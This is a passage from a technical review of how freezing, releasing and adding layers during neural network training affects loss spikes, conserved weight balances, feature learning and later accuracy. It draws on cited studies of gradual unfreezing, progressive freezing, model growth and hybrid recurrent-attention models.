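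It is hard to predict how even the split will be near the critical rate. Liang and Montúfar prove that, right at the boundary, arbitrarily small changes to the starting weights can lead to solutions with very different splits, or to the saddle at a = b = 0. They also observed chaotic behaviour in deep networks trained on real data. If a release causes a large spike, one run is poor evidence of where the weights usually end up. Repeating the release from slightly perturbed copies of the checkpoint would show how much the outcome varies.

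The range from 2/S to 4/S applies less well to practical networks. Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same three regimes in several image classifiers trained with squared loss and without momentum, but the upper limit was about 12/S for networks with ReLU units. The loss rose for fewer than ten steps. They left the usual softmax loss and momentum as open questions. For logistic and exponential losses, *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) finds that the effect depends on how the classes can be separated. None of these networks had a component released partway through training. I would not use 4/S or 12/S to decide whether a spike will settle in a transformer trained with Adam.

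### The balance that release leaves in place

A release without a spike has a different lasting effect. The two-weight model conserves b² − a² while both weights train, because in continuous time da/dt = b·e and db/dt = a·e, which gives

d(b² − a²)/dt = 2b·(a·e) − 2a·(b·e) = 0

During the freeze, the second term disappears, so the difference grows from 0 to 98. After release, it is conserved again, at 98. With small steps, the released run ends at *a* = 0.101 and *b* = 9.90. It fits the data as well as the baseline run, but *a* has moved by only 1% since release.

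With finite steps, each update multiplies b² − a² by exactly 1 − η²e², where η is the learning rate and e is the error. This factor is close to 1 when the error is small, but at a learning rate of 0.03 the difference fell from 98 to 11 during the loss spike. In this model, the run that looks unstable undoes more of the freeze's effect than the smooth run does.

Transformers have similar conserved quantities, which depend on the parts involved. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, prove that for each attention head without rotary position encodings, continuous-time training conserves

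QᵀQ − KᵀK and VᵀV − OᵀO

where Q, K, V and O are the query, key, value and output matrices. Freezing only the query matrix while the key matrix trains changes the first of these. Freezing the whole head changes neither, because none of its matrices move. Rotary encodings, which many current language models use, leave a weaker set of query-key laws. Ordinary feed-forward layers with GELU or SiLU units have no conserved quantity at all, although the gated SwiGLU version does.

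Training also conserves fewer quantities between layers than within them. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove that in convolutional residual networks, no conservation law links consecutive linear layers that straddle two residual blocks. Freezing a whole block can still change what the other blocks learn, but this theory gives no reason to expect that change to last after the block is unfrozen.

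Weight decay and Adam weaken the conservation laws further. Marcotte and colleagues' result for weight decay implies that b² − a² shrinks exponentially, halving about every 3,500 steps under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1. For a simplified Adam without memory, they found no conserved quantities in two-layer linear networks or attention layers, except when each layer has a single weight, where |a| − |b| is conserved. The two-weight model therefore makes the imbalance seem to last longer under Adam than it would in a larger network.

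Tran and colleagues tested the laws in vision and language transformers trained by gradient descent. The drift grew with the number of steps and the square of the learning rate, as the theory predicts. Computing the same quantity, QᵀQ − KᵀK, in the baseline and released runs of a freezing experiment would show directly whether the freeze left a lasting imbalance in a head.

### Unbalanced weights and feature learning

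An imbalance affects later learning as well as the final weights. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, analysed a network y = a·(w·x), in which the vector w is the earlier layer and each layer has its own learning rate. The conserved quantity is

δ = η_w·a² − η_a·‖w‖²

Freezing *a* means setting η_a to zero, so δ reduces to η_w·a², and conserving δ implies only that *a* is constant. When *a* is released, η_a becomes positive, and the weights at that moment set a new value of δ for the rest of training.

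If δ is strongly negative, as it is after freezing *a* at a small value, the later layer learns faster. Suppose a = 0.1 and w has length 10. The gradient of w is a tenth of what it would be with a = 1, and w is ten times as long as in the balanced solution, so its direction turns about 100 times more slowly. If the correct direction changes after release, the network first adjusts *a* to fit what it can with the old direction, and only later turns w.

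Kunin and colleagues describe this as lazy learning followed by a delayed rich phase. In lazy learning, the network fits the data mainly by reweighting its existing features, while in rich learning the features themselves change. A strongly positive δ makes the earlier layer learn faster. Learning is still lazy in their single-neuron linear model, but in ReLU networks the features can change rapidly, because small changes to the earlier weights alter which units respond to which inputs. In one of their experiments, starting this way shortened the time a network took to generalise on modular arithmetic after memorising the training data.

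The order of freezing could therefore matter. δ falls when a late layer is frozen at small weights while an early one grows, and rises when an early layer is frozen while a late one grows. Fast feature learning in a released early layer might come partly from the large weights in later layers. But the theory describes networks at the start of training, when most of the error remains. A component released after the task is solved receives little gradient, whatever the value of δ.

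### Measurements during unfreezing

The nearest direct evidence comes from *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024). Liu and Gurevych trained ResNet18, an image classifier, from scratch while unfreezing its blocks one by one from the output end. They measured how much small perturbations of the weights raised the loss, on average and in the worst case. They also tracked the trace of the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to its weights. *FUN with Fisher* (2023), an earlier study of adapters (small trainable modules added to a pretrained model), had used the same trace as a guide to curvature.

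Freezing blocks for longer kept all three measures higher than in ordinary training, and unfreezing lowered them. The rule that release can't lower sharpness applies only at the instant of release, before any weight has moved, so this result doesn't contradict it. Extra directions can only make the worst perturbation worse, so the worst-case measure can't fall at that instant either. The fall must come from the training that followed. Liu and Gurevych also divided the Fisher trace by the number of trainable weights, so adding many insensitive weights could lower it even if the steepest direction became steeper. When they fine-tuned a pretrained image transformer, the early pattern was less consistent.

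No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the largest curvature immediately before and after a layer was unfrozen or added. The calculation above shows that release can cause a curvature spike, but how often this happens in large networks is unknown.

### Finding the cause of a spike

Measuring curvature used to take too much computation for large models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues describe a method that needs much less in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026). They take the update the optimiser is about to make and find the smallest learning rate at which it would raise the loss. To find this critical rate, they double or halve a first guess until they bracket it, then narrow the bracket by bisection, which usually takes five or six forward passes in total. Dividing 2 by the critical rate gives a measure of curvature along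 the update. They tracked this measure in language models of up to 7 billion weights.

In the two-weight model, the critical rate is 200 just before release and 0.02 just after it, so the test would have predicted the spike at a learning rate of 0.1. Under Adam, the test is worth running twice on the same checkpoint, once with the stored optimiser state and once with a fresh one. If the planned learning rate is above the critical rate only with the stored state, that state is the likely cause of the spike. If it is above the critical rate both times, resetting the optimiser won't be enough.

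A safe first step does not guarantee that later steps will be safe, because the update may initially point away from the steepest direction. The test should therefore be repeated over the next few steps. It should also cover several batches, since *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) argues that the largest curvature is only distantly related to training when gradients are noisy. The baseline run needs the same measurements. Kalra and colleagues found that ordinary training at a constant learning rate tends to raise sharpness until it hovers around the stability limit, a state called the edge of stability. A network already in that state has little room for any curvature that release adds.

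Reruns from the checkpoint saved just before release can then separate the possible causes:

| Change to the rerun | What the result suggests |
|---|---|
| Reset the released component's optimiser state | If the spike disappears, outdated moments contributed to it |
| Apply the same reset to the baseline run | If the baseline run spikes too, the reset itself is a cause |
| Use plain gradient descent after release | If the loss still spikes at a rate above 2/S but not below it, curvature is sufficient to cause a spike |
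| Use 64-bit arithmetic | If the spike disappears, rounding error was the cause |

Lowering the learning rate under Adam is a weaker test, because it reduces both kinds of spike at release. It may also only delay a spike caused by the second moment. In the quadratic example from Bai and colleagues, the spike still occurred once the square root of the second moment had fallen in proportion to the learning rate.

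The last row matters mainly late in training. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) traces one kind of repeated spike to low-precision arithmetic. Switching to 64-bit numbers eliminates these spikes, but would not remove a curvature instability. The paper also proves that under cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the largest curvature approaches zero as the network's predictions on every training example approach certainty. At that stage, curvature is unlikely to explain a spike unless release has changed it.

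If the tests suggest that curvature is the cause, measuring it separately for each layer can locate the source. Li and colleagues did this for layers followed by normalisation, comparing each layer's weight norm with the value at which the layer should become unstable. The source may also lie outside the released component. *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics* attributes loss spikes in a small transformer to the high curvature of its normalisation layers. A release that changes the inputs to such layers could trigger a spike there while the released weights remain stable.

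## What do methods that freeze or unfreeze layers in stages teach?

Most people who freeze and unfreeze layers want to make a network more accurate or train it with less compute. They seldom study what a particular layer learned, and they often change the learning rate or the number of trainable weights along with the freeze, so their experiments are poor tests of how circuits form. The experiments are still useful evidence about side effects, because they cover larger networks and a wider range of data than most freezing experiments in interpretability.

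### Unfreezing from the top down

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, proposed gradual unfreezing as part of a recipe for adapting a language model to sort texts into categories. They pretrained a three-layer recurrent network on 103 million words of Wikipedia, trained it further on text from the new task, and added new output layers. They then trained the classifier in stages:

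1. Train only the last layer for one epoch (one pass through the data).
2. Unfreeze the layer below it and train both for another epoch.
3. Continue downwards until every layer is training.

They started at the top because the last layer contains the least general knowledge, and they feared that training every layer at once would erase what the network had learned from Wikipedia. Their validation error rates give only weak support for the unfreezing itself:

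| How the classifier trained | Film reviews | Question types | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 6.49% | 16.09% | 8.38% |
| All layers at once | 6.87% | 6.86% | 5.81% |
| Gradual unfreezing | 6.37% | 6.86% | 5.81% |
| Gradual unfreezing with a new learning-rate schedule | 5.04% | 6.02% | 5.35% |

On two of the three datasets, gradual unfreezing had the same error rate as training every layer at once. The larger gains came with a learning rate that rose over the first tenth of training and then fell. Howard and Ruder did not report results for that schedule with all layers trained from the start, so we can't tell whether the schedule works without gradual unfreezing.

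### What a random output layer does to good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives a clearer reason for training the top of a network first. The paper covers pretrained image networks with a new output layer, which starts with random weights or zeros and so makes large errors at first. If the whole network is trainable, those errors also change the pretrained layers, which may have needed no correction.

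The two-weight model needs only a small extension to show the damage. Suppose a network computes

y = v·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where v is the output layer and b₁ and b₂ are pretrained features. Let the correct answer be x₁ + x₂ and let pretraining have set both features to 1, so the only thing left to learn is v = 1. Now suppose that x₂ is 0 in every training example. The gradient of b₂ is proportional to x₂, so b₂ never changes, while v and b₁ train together and conserve b₁² − v². With small steps, training ends as follows:

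| v at the start | b₁ at the end | Output for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | Output for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |

All three networks fit the training data perfectly, but only the one whose output layer started at the right value is also correct on the unfamiliar input. In the other two, b₁ made part of the correction that v should have made. A lower learning rate would not help, because these results already assume very small steps. This damage is therefore separate from the loss spikes that stale moments or high curvature can cause.

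Freezing b₁ and b₂ while v trains solves the problem, because v reaches 1 and no error remains to change the features once they are unfrozen. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks with perfect pretrained features. They also prove that, with a randomly initialised output layer, ordinary fine-tuning has some error on unfamiliar data at every point in training, so stopping early can't avoid it.

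Their experiments covered ten cases in which the test images differed from the training images, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs. The averages were:

| What trained | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Whole network from the start | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer first, then the whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

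Measurements of the features partly support the explanation. On a dataset of animal pictures, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188, compared with 0.0011 when the output layer trained first. But ordinary fine-tuning also moved the features of unfamiliar images nearly as far, by 0.0167. In the linear theory, features in directions that the training data does not cover stay fixed. The theory therefore accounts for the benefit of training the output layer first better than it describes which features move.

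Whether it is better to leave the features alone also depends on their quality, because the error signal that would harm good features improves those that need correcting. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained network, training the whole network gave 71% accuracy on unfamiliar animal pictures, compared with 66% for training only the output layer.

The effect of releasing a layer therefore depends on the layers above it, because the released layer's gradient passes through their weights. If a researcher releases a trained early layer while the later layers are still random, the early layer may lose its function even though nothing was wrong with it. If the researcher waits until the later layers fit the task, the early layer may barely change, which could look like evidence that it had nothing more to learn. One control is to release the early layer twice from the same checkpoint,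 once with the output layer unchanged and once with the output layer reset to random weights. If the early layer deteriorates only in the second run, the gradient from the output layer is the likely cause.

### Unfreezing a network that has learned nothing yet

Gradual unfreezing can also affect a network with no pretrained features to protect. Liu and Gurevych used it early in training to see how it changed accuracy on data unlike the training set. Their algorithm divides the network into L blocks and starts by training only the output layer. Every k steps, it unfreezes the next block down, so the whole network is trainable after k·L steps. ResNet18 is divided into five blocks, so with k = 250, the top block starts training at step 250 and the block nearest the input at step 1,250. Each block stays at its initial value until it is unfrozen.

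They used the Fisher trace, which they had measured alongside the effect of small weight perturbations, to choose the unfreezing interval k. For a network with weights w, it is

tr(F) = average over inputs x of E‖∇ log p_w(ŷ | x)‖²

where the label ŷ comes from the network's own predictions, not from the dataset. The trace changes rapidly at the start of training and then settles. Liu and Gurevych set k to roughly the step at which it settled, and tested ResNet18 on ordinary images and on versions with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions:

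| Dataset | Ordinary images, standard training | Ordinary images, gradual unfreezing | Corrupted images, standard training | Corrupted images, gradual unfreezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.06% | 98.91% | 33.36% | 54.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.32% | 93.02% | 72.36% | 73.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.07% | 70.78% | 45.10% | 45.82% |

The gain on corrupted digits is large but fragile. Accuracy on those images varied between runs with a standard deviation of more than 10 points, even with standard training. At a tenth of the learning rate, the largest gain from any value of k fell from 30.6 points to 4.1. The CIFAR gains are small and matter mainly as part of a pattern that also appeared in pretrained networks. For example, an image transformer's accuracy on unfamiliar styles of picture rose from 35.34% to 37.86%.

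On the CIFAR datasets, once the freezing interval k exceeded about 800 to 1,000 steps, accuracy on ordinary images began to fall quickly while accuracy on corrupted images was still improving. Intervals chosen from the Fisher trace did better on corrupted images than 83% of randomly chosen intervals, so the trace seems to be a useful guide to timing. It is less useful for predicting the final result, because gradual unfreezing improved accuracy on corrupted images even though it raised the trace early in training, which many researchers would take as a bad sign.

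Liu and Gurevych suspect that gradual unfreezing protects features in pretrained networks in the way Kumar and colleagues describe. That can't explain the gains in a network trained from scratch, because its lower layers start out random. In that setting, they found that gradients from small batches agreed more closely with the full-dataset gradient while blocks were still frozen, which might keep the network from learning accidental patterns in the first few batches. They also found that changing the learning-rate warmup or delaying a penalty on the Fisher trace had effects that depended on timing, although the gains were smaller. Some of the benefit may therefore come from limiting early learning in general.

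Ordinary test accuracy can hide a change of this kind in a freezing experiment. The two sets of digit classifiers differed by 0.15 points on clean images and by more than 20 on corrupted ones. A researcher who compared only the clean scores would conclude that the freeze had no lasting effect, so it is worth testing the baseline and released runs on unfamiliar data too.

### Freezing layers one by one

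Progressive freezing starts with the whole network trainable and freezes it in stages, usually to save computation. The order in which layers are frozen is based partly on how the backward pass works. *SmartFRZ* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) explains that freezing a layer always avoids calculating gradients for its own weights, but the error signal must still pass through it unless every earlier layer is also frozen. Freezing from the input upwards therefore saves the most computation, whether or not the layers finish learning in that order.

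Brock, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *FreezeOut*, used a timetable fixed before training. If t is the fraction of the run completed and layer i is due to freeze at tᵢ, its learning rate is

αᵢ(t) = ½·αᵢ(0)·(1 + cos(πt/tᵢ))

With five layers and a first freeze halfway through the run, the freezing times would be 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. In one version, Brock and colleagues also divided each layer's starting learning rate by its freezing time tᵢ. Layers that froze earlier therefore started with a higher rate, and the learning rate summed over the run was the same for every layer.

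FreezeOut assumes that early layers settle first, because they tend to learn simple features such as edge detectors, and it does not check whether a layer has settled. On CIFAR-100, it cut the training time of a DenseNet, an image classifier with many connections between layers, by up to 20% and raised the test error by at most 3% of its original value. A wide residual network trained about 20% faster with no loss of accuracy, but VGG, which has no connections that skip layers, did not benefit. Brock and colleagues suggest that skip connections may be important for the method to work. That would fit the resetting experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which residual networks tolerated resetting better.

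A FreezeOut layer always looks settled just before it freezes, because its learning rate is almost zero and its weights would barely move even if its gradient were large. The same is true of every layer at the end of a cosine schedule, so any measurement of weight change has to be read alongside the learning rate.

### When has a layer finished learning?

Some methods try to detect when a layer has finished learning. AutoFreeze, which Li and colleagues compared with SmartFRZ, tracks how the size of the gradients changes. A small gradient can mean that a layer has finished learning, but it can also mean that the rest of the network can't use that layer yet.

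In the baseline run of the two-weight model, the first update of *a* is 0.0099. Updates grow to about 0.038 in the middle of training, then fall below 0.01 again when the product *ab* reaches about 0.9. A rule that froze *a* as soon as its update fell below 0.01 would freeze it at its initial value, and the network would then need 1,650 steps instead of 30. The rule fails because updates are small both before a weight has started to learn and when it has almost finished. The same mistake could occur in transformers that spend a long time on a plateau.

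SmartFRZ uses a small attention-based network to decide when to freeze each layer. This predictor examines 1,024 weights sampled from the layer at up to 30 points in its history. Li and colleagues trained it as follows:

1. Train an image classifier to the end and keep it as a reference.
2. Train the same architecture again on the same data, and save its weights at intervals.
3. At each interval, compare every layer's outputs with those of the matching layer in the reference.
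4. Label a layer as ready to freeze once the similarity stops changing.
5. Train the predictor to reproduce these labels from the weight history alone.

They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y contain the two layers' outputs for the same images, it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

where each norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Similarity to the reference fluctuated as training went on, and layers did not always settle in order. In one ResNet50, layer 30 settled before layers 10 and 20, which contradicts the assumption behind a strict timetable.

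The results for training ResNet50 from scratch on ImageNet show how much accuracy a poor choice can cost:

| Freezing method | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.89% | 780 minutes |
| Fixed timetable | 75.45% | 626 minutes |
| Gradient rule (AutoFreeze) | 74.06% | 682 minutes |
| SmartFRZ | 76.80% | 621 minutes |

These are averages over five runs, and the gaps of 1.4 and 2.8 points are much larger than the variation between runs. The gradient rule did less harm when the network was already pretrained. On CIFAR-100, it reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 81.68% to 81.30%, a drop smaller than the spread of the rule's results. We would expect this if the rule sometimes freezes layers before they finish learning, since a pretrained layer loses less by stopping early. The results don't prove it, because Li and colleagues did not unfreeze those layers to see whether they would keep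 improving.

A small change in weights therefore doesn't show that a layer has finished learning. A stable similarity score is better evidence, but still incomplete. CKA doesn't change if a layer's whole output rotates, so the score can be stable while the directions the layer writes in, which later layers depend on, are still changing. SmartFRZ also learned its rule from runs whose outcome was already known, much as lottery-ticket experiments use a finished network to choose which weights to set to zero. Researchers can test more directly whether a component has finished learning by freezing it at that point and comparing the result with the baseline run.

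### Growing a network on top of frozen layers

Other methods add layers during training. Bochkov (2025), in *Growing Transformers*, trained three transformer layers, froze them, stacked three new layers on top, and repeated this to reach nine layers. At each stage, only the newest layers and the output layer were trainable. The token embeddings stayed fixed at values derived from the appearance of each character.

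The new layers started with random weights, so adding them disrupted the network. The training loss rose from 1.44 at step 600,000 to 2.02 at step 650,000, then fell to 1.43 by step 700,000. By step 850,000 it had fallen only to 1.42 (a perplexity of 4.12), while a nine-layer network with the same fixed embeddings, in which all the layers had trained from the start, reached 1.31 (a perplexity of 3.71).

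Comparing the networks earlier in training would have favoured the grown one. At step 100,000, its loss was 1.76, compared with 2.47 for the ordinary network, which didn't overtake it until about step 600,000. Bochkov presents the method as a way to save memory, since it trains 105 million weights at a time instead of 180.5 million, and doesn't claim that it matches ordinary training. Each result comes from a single run, and the experiment can't separate the effect of random new layers from that of never unfreezing the old ones.

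A longer run gives a hint about the second of these. Bochkov grew a 16-layer model in four stages and, after each stage from the second on, trained small matrices that adjusted every layer. During the last of these adjustment periods, the model's score rose from 24.58% to 28.92% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which random guessing gives 25%. But the probability of sampling instruction examples also rose, from 5% to 33%, so the better score may have come from the data.

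### Adding parts without changing the output

Researchers can avoid the initial spike by making the new parts contribute nothing at first, so that the larger network computes the same function as the smaller one. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) calls this function preservation and lists two ways to achieve it when adding depth. One is to set a new layer's output weights to zero, so the residual connection passes the old signal through unchanged.

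Shen, Walsh and colleagues (2022), in *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models*, pointed out that a grown model should both preserve the smaller model's loss and learn as fast as a model of the same size that reached that loss by ordinary training. The way the new weights are set can guarantee the first property, but the second has to be checked by training. When they doubled the number of layers, they set the normalisation weights and all biases of each new layer to zero. The new layer then has no effect on the output, but its large weight matrices also receive no gradient on the first step, because their inputs are zero. Only the normalisation parameters and some of the biases can change on that step.

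Shen and colleagues found that after a network grows, Adam could take many steps to rebuild its moment estimates, and training could be unstable in the meantime, so they enlarged the moments together with the weights. For instance, if growth halves a weight's gradient, the first moment should be halved and the second divided by four. With these adjustments, staged training used up to 22% less computation. *UpLoop* (2026) also copies Adam's moments along with the layers, while *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether to copy or reset them.

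### A smooth start can lead to a worse finish

In *SPARKLING*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that an undisturbed loss can be misleading. They trained a language model with 2.5 billion weights, 0.5 billion of which are active for each token. Halfway through a run of 200 billion tokens, they doubled the width of its feed-forward layers from 512 to 1,024.

One way to widen a layer is to set the new weights on one side to zero and leave the old weights unchanged, which keeps the output exactly the same. Yu and colleagues compared this with a version that also multiplied the wider layer's outgoing weights by 1/√2, or about 0.71. The scaling weakens the layer's output at first, so the loss jumps more, but the scaled version finished with a lower loss.

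They explain this by the typical size of the activations. Once the new units become active, a sum over twice as many inputs has about twice the variance, so the layer's output grows by a factor of √2 unless the weights shrink. The layers above it were trained on smaller inputs, and this layer would also contribute too much to the residual stream. Scaling the weights in advance allows for that growth but causes a temporary mismatch.

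Yu and colleagues report the same pattern for all five combinations of copied, random and zero weights that they tried. The pattern is hard to explain when both the incoming and outgoing weights are copies, because their rule then halves the outgoing weights, which should leave the output unchanged and prevent a jump in the loss.

The fully copied version also had a different problem. Suppose a unit has incoming weight u and outgoing weight w, and growth replaces it with two copies:

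output = (w/2)·f(ux) + (w/2)·f(ux)

The copies receive the same gradients and take the same steps, so they remain identical. The layer has twice as many weights but can do no more than before. This version finished significantly behind the other scaled versions. Yu and colleagues broke the symmetry by resetting the optimiser state of only the new copies and giving them their own learning-rate warmup. The complete method used up to 35% less compute than training the larger model from scratch.

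This may also help to explain the disagreement over copying optimiser state. The copied layers in *UpLoop* sit at different depths, so they normally receive different inputs and gradients, and their weights can drift apart. Two copies of a unit in the same layer, however, stay identical unless something treats them differently.

The results in *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) also favour methods that disturb the network at first. The most effective growth method was to stack copies of whole layers, which changes the network's output. Adding 20% random noise to a method that had preserved the output improved perplexity by 0.27 after 40 billion tokens, although more noise made perplexity worse.

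A disturbance isn't always necessary, however. *Quantifying Depth Sufficiency in Residual Neural Networks* (2026) added blocks to four image classifiers without changing the functions they computed, and the final training losses were close to those of the same architectures trained from scratch. A network grown this way therefore need not remain stuck near its old solution. The comparison is weak evidence about efficiency, though, because the grown networks had a head start from their earlier training.

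The timing of the loss measurement can resolve part of this conflict. *Landscape-Aware Growing* (2024) enlarged a BERT language model from 12 to 16 layers at step 500,000, using several methods, and trained each version for another 100,000 steps. The loss immediately after growth predicted the final loss poorly, but the loss 5,000 steps later correlated strongly with it.

The same caution applies when a freezing experiment replaces or releases a component. If the loss doesn't jump, the change has preserved the network's output at that moment, but the gradients, the scale of later activations and the optimiser state may have changed. In the two-weight model, an extreme example, a release with very small steps causes no spike but leaves a permanent imbalance between *a* and *b*. Researchers should therefore compare the loss again after several thousand steps and at the end of training.

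| Lesson | Evidence | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of a release depends on the layers above the released component | In the work of Kumar and colleagues, training the output layer first raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 59.3% to 68.9% | The benefit depends on good pretrained features, and the proof covers only two-layer linear networks |
| A short freeze can change how a network handles unfamiliar data while ordinary accuracy stays almost the same | Liu and Gurevych raised accuracy on corrupted digits from 33% to 54%, with a loss of 0.15 points on clean ones | The gain varied widely between runs and was much smaller at a lower learning rate |
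| A layer that barely changes may still have much to learn | On ImageNet, a gradient-based freezing rule lost 2.8 points, compared with 0.1 for the predictor by Li and colleagues | Nobody released the frozen layers to measure what they had left to learn |
| Recovery from a loss spike does not mean that training is back on course | In Bochkov's nine-layer model, the loss recovered after growth but ended at 1.42, against 1.31 for ordinary training | Single runs, with the older layers still frozen at the end |
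| Preserving the loss at the moment of change does not preserve later training | Yu and colleagues found that the version with the smaller initial jump finished with the higher loss | Four image classifiers in *Quantifying Depth Sufficiency in Residual Neural Networks* showed no clear disadvantage from preserving the function |

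## How should learning after release be interpreted?

Fast learning after release does not by itself show that the freeze had been holding back something the rest of the network could already use. The optimiser may be taking oversized steps, or the learning rate may happen to be high at that point in the schedule. If a component never recovers, another part of the network may have taken over its role, or the component may be training too slowly to regain it.

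### What sets the speed of learning

In the two-weight model, each update of the released weight *a* is the learning rate times its partner *b* times the remaining error, 1 − ab. Suppose both weights start at 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.1. If *a* is trained from the start, its first update is 0.0099. If *a* is instead frozen for 500 steps, *b* grows to 4.0, and the first update of *a* after release is 0.24, about 24 times as large. The increase is less than 40-fold, even though *b* is 40 times as large, because the remaining error has fallen by about 40%.

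If we instead wait 4,600 steps before release, *b* is 9.9, the error is 0.01, and the first update is again 0.0099. This update is small because little error remains, whereas the update at step 0 was small because *b* was too small to pass on much of the error.

A larger gradient after release therefore still needs an explanation. Under Adam, step size is an even weaker guide, because outdated moment estimates alone can enlarge the steps.

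The learning rate can also prevent recovery. The last tenth of a cosine schedule that ends at zero contains only 0.16% of the learning rate summed over the whole run. A component released there will hardly move, whatever its gradient. If the learning rate is still high and the component stays idle, it is more likely that another part has taken over its function and removed the error it would have learned from. (A curvature spike at release can also damage the parts it depends on, but that should be visible in the loss.)

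### Recurrent layers and attention compete for one task

The most direct evidence comes from *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, in which Shen and colleagues studied models that combine attention with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer reads text in order and compresses it into a fixed-size memory, while attention can look back at every earlier token. Attention is better at precise retrieval, so designers of hybrid models usually want it to do that job.

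The small model had 3.6 million weights and four blocks, alternating between recurrence and attention. It read five random digits, then 64 or 8,192 spaces, and had to reproduce the digits. To find out which layers did the retrieval, the researchers took two inputs that differed in one digit, *a* in the first and *b* in the second. While the model processed the first input, they replaced one layer's output at the answer position with its output for the second. If z is the score the model gives each possible answer, the layer's retrieval ability is

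(z_a − z_b) without the replacement − (z_a − z_b) with the replacement

If the replacement cuts the model's preference for the correct digit from 8 to 3, the layer's retrieval ability is 5.

In the baseline run, the recurrent layers came to dominate retrieval. In further runs, the researchers froze the recurrent blocks after anywhere from 0 to 600 updates and kept training the rest of the network until update 1,500. Attention's retrieval ability rose sharply as soon as the recurrent blocks stopped learning.

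In a second set of runs, Shen and colleagues released the recurrent blocks at update 501. Attention ended up with more retrieval ability than in the continued-freeze run if the freeze had begun before about update 125, and with less if it had begun later. The change appeared almost immediately after release. They infer that when the freeze began early, attention was already far enough ahead at retrieval that the recurrent layers took on other functions. When it began later, they think, attention's lead was too small to keep the recurrent layers from taking over retrieval again.

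They also measured attention's gradients over ten seeds. With the recurrent layers frozen, the gradient norm gradually rose to about ten times its baseline value, and releasing those layers substantially reduced the excess. All branches used the clipping factor computed in the baseline run, so differences in gradient clipping can't explain these changes.

The tenfold figure is the ratio of attention's gradient norm in the frozen run to its gradient norm in the baseline, so it would rise even if the frozen run's norm stayed constant while the baseline's shrank. That would still fit the theory, since a baseline model whose recurrent layers have learned retrieval has less error left for attention to correct. But it would mean that freezing preserved the learning signal rather than amplifying it. Plotting the two norms separately would show which happened.

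### What happened at update 125?

The released and continued-freeze runs share a checkpoint, data order and learning-rate schedule, so we can be fairly confident about the direction of the release effect. The reason the direction changes at about update 125 is less clear.

The recurrent blocks were always released at update 501, so a freeze that began earlier also lasted longer. Freezing after update 50 gives 450 frozen updates, while freezing after update 400 gives 100. The frozen weights also differ, because blocks frozen after update 50 have learned much less retrieval than those frozen after update 400. An early start, a long freeze or less capable frozen weights could each explain attention's lasting lead.

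The learning-rate warmup widens the difference between the early starts. It lasted 100 updates. If it was linear, the recurrent blocks had received the equivalent of 13 full-rate updates by update 50 and about 75 by update 125. The split therefore comes soon after the blocks begin to train at the full rate. At release, the learning rate was about 82% of its peak in every run, so the learning rate at that point can't explain why some runs gained and others lost.

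In the retrieval runs, Shen and colleagues froze whole blocks, including their feed-forward layers and normalisation, but in the gradient runs they froze only the recurrent mixers. Some of attention's gain in the retrieval runs could therefore have come from freezing the feed-forward layers, and the gradient runs can't rule this out. Repeating the release experiment with only the mixers frozen would help test this.

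Outdated optimiser state is a less likely explanation. The small runs kept Adam's moments, but with β₂ = 0.95 any overshoot should be small and brief, and the runs continued for 1,000 updates after release.

Separating the effect of a freeze's start from that of its duration takes at least four freezes, for example with starts at updates 50 and 300 and durations of 100 and 200 updates. The releases would come at updates 150, 250, 400 and 500, so the learning rate would need to be constant to keep its schedule from affecting the result. Each run should also train for the same number of updates after release. If attention keeps its lead after both early freezes but neither late one, the start matters more than the duration.

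### Does the lead last in language models?

Shen and colleagues turned the result into a training method, Better Layer Division. It holds the recurrent blocks at their initial values for the first eleventh of the training tokens, then trains everything. They compared it with ordinary training on web text, in models with three recurrent blocks for each attention block. The first number in each cell is for ordinary training and the second for the new method:

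| Model size | Training loss | Recall tasks | Long-context tests (RULER) | Long-context perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 3.590 / 3.570 | 10.4% / 14.1% | 2.8% / 8.8% | 258.5 / 108.6 |
| 250 million | 3.284 / 3.264 | 21.5% / 25.3% | 17.3% / 21.0% | 57.2 / 18.0 |
| 390 million | 3.161 / 3.144 | 26.7% / 31.3% | 22.3% / 26.9% | 17.1 / 11.2 |
| 510 million | 3.055 / 3.046 | 30.5% / 34.7% | 25.3% / 29.4% | 14.6 / 9.2 |
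| 750 million | 2.977 / 2.971 | 33.5% / 37.5% | 26.5% / 32.8% | 12.7 / 8.1 |
| 1 billion | 2.874 / 2.868 | 36.5% / 38.1% | 32.8% / 36.0% | 7.7 / 6.5 |

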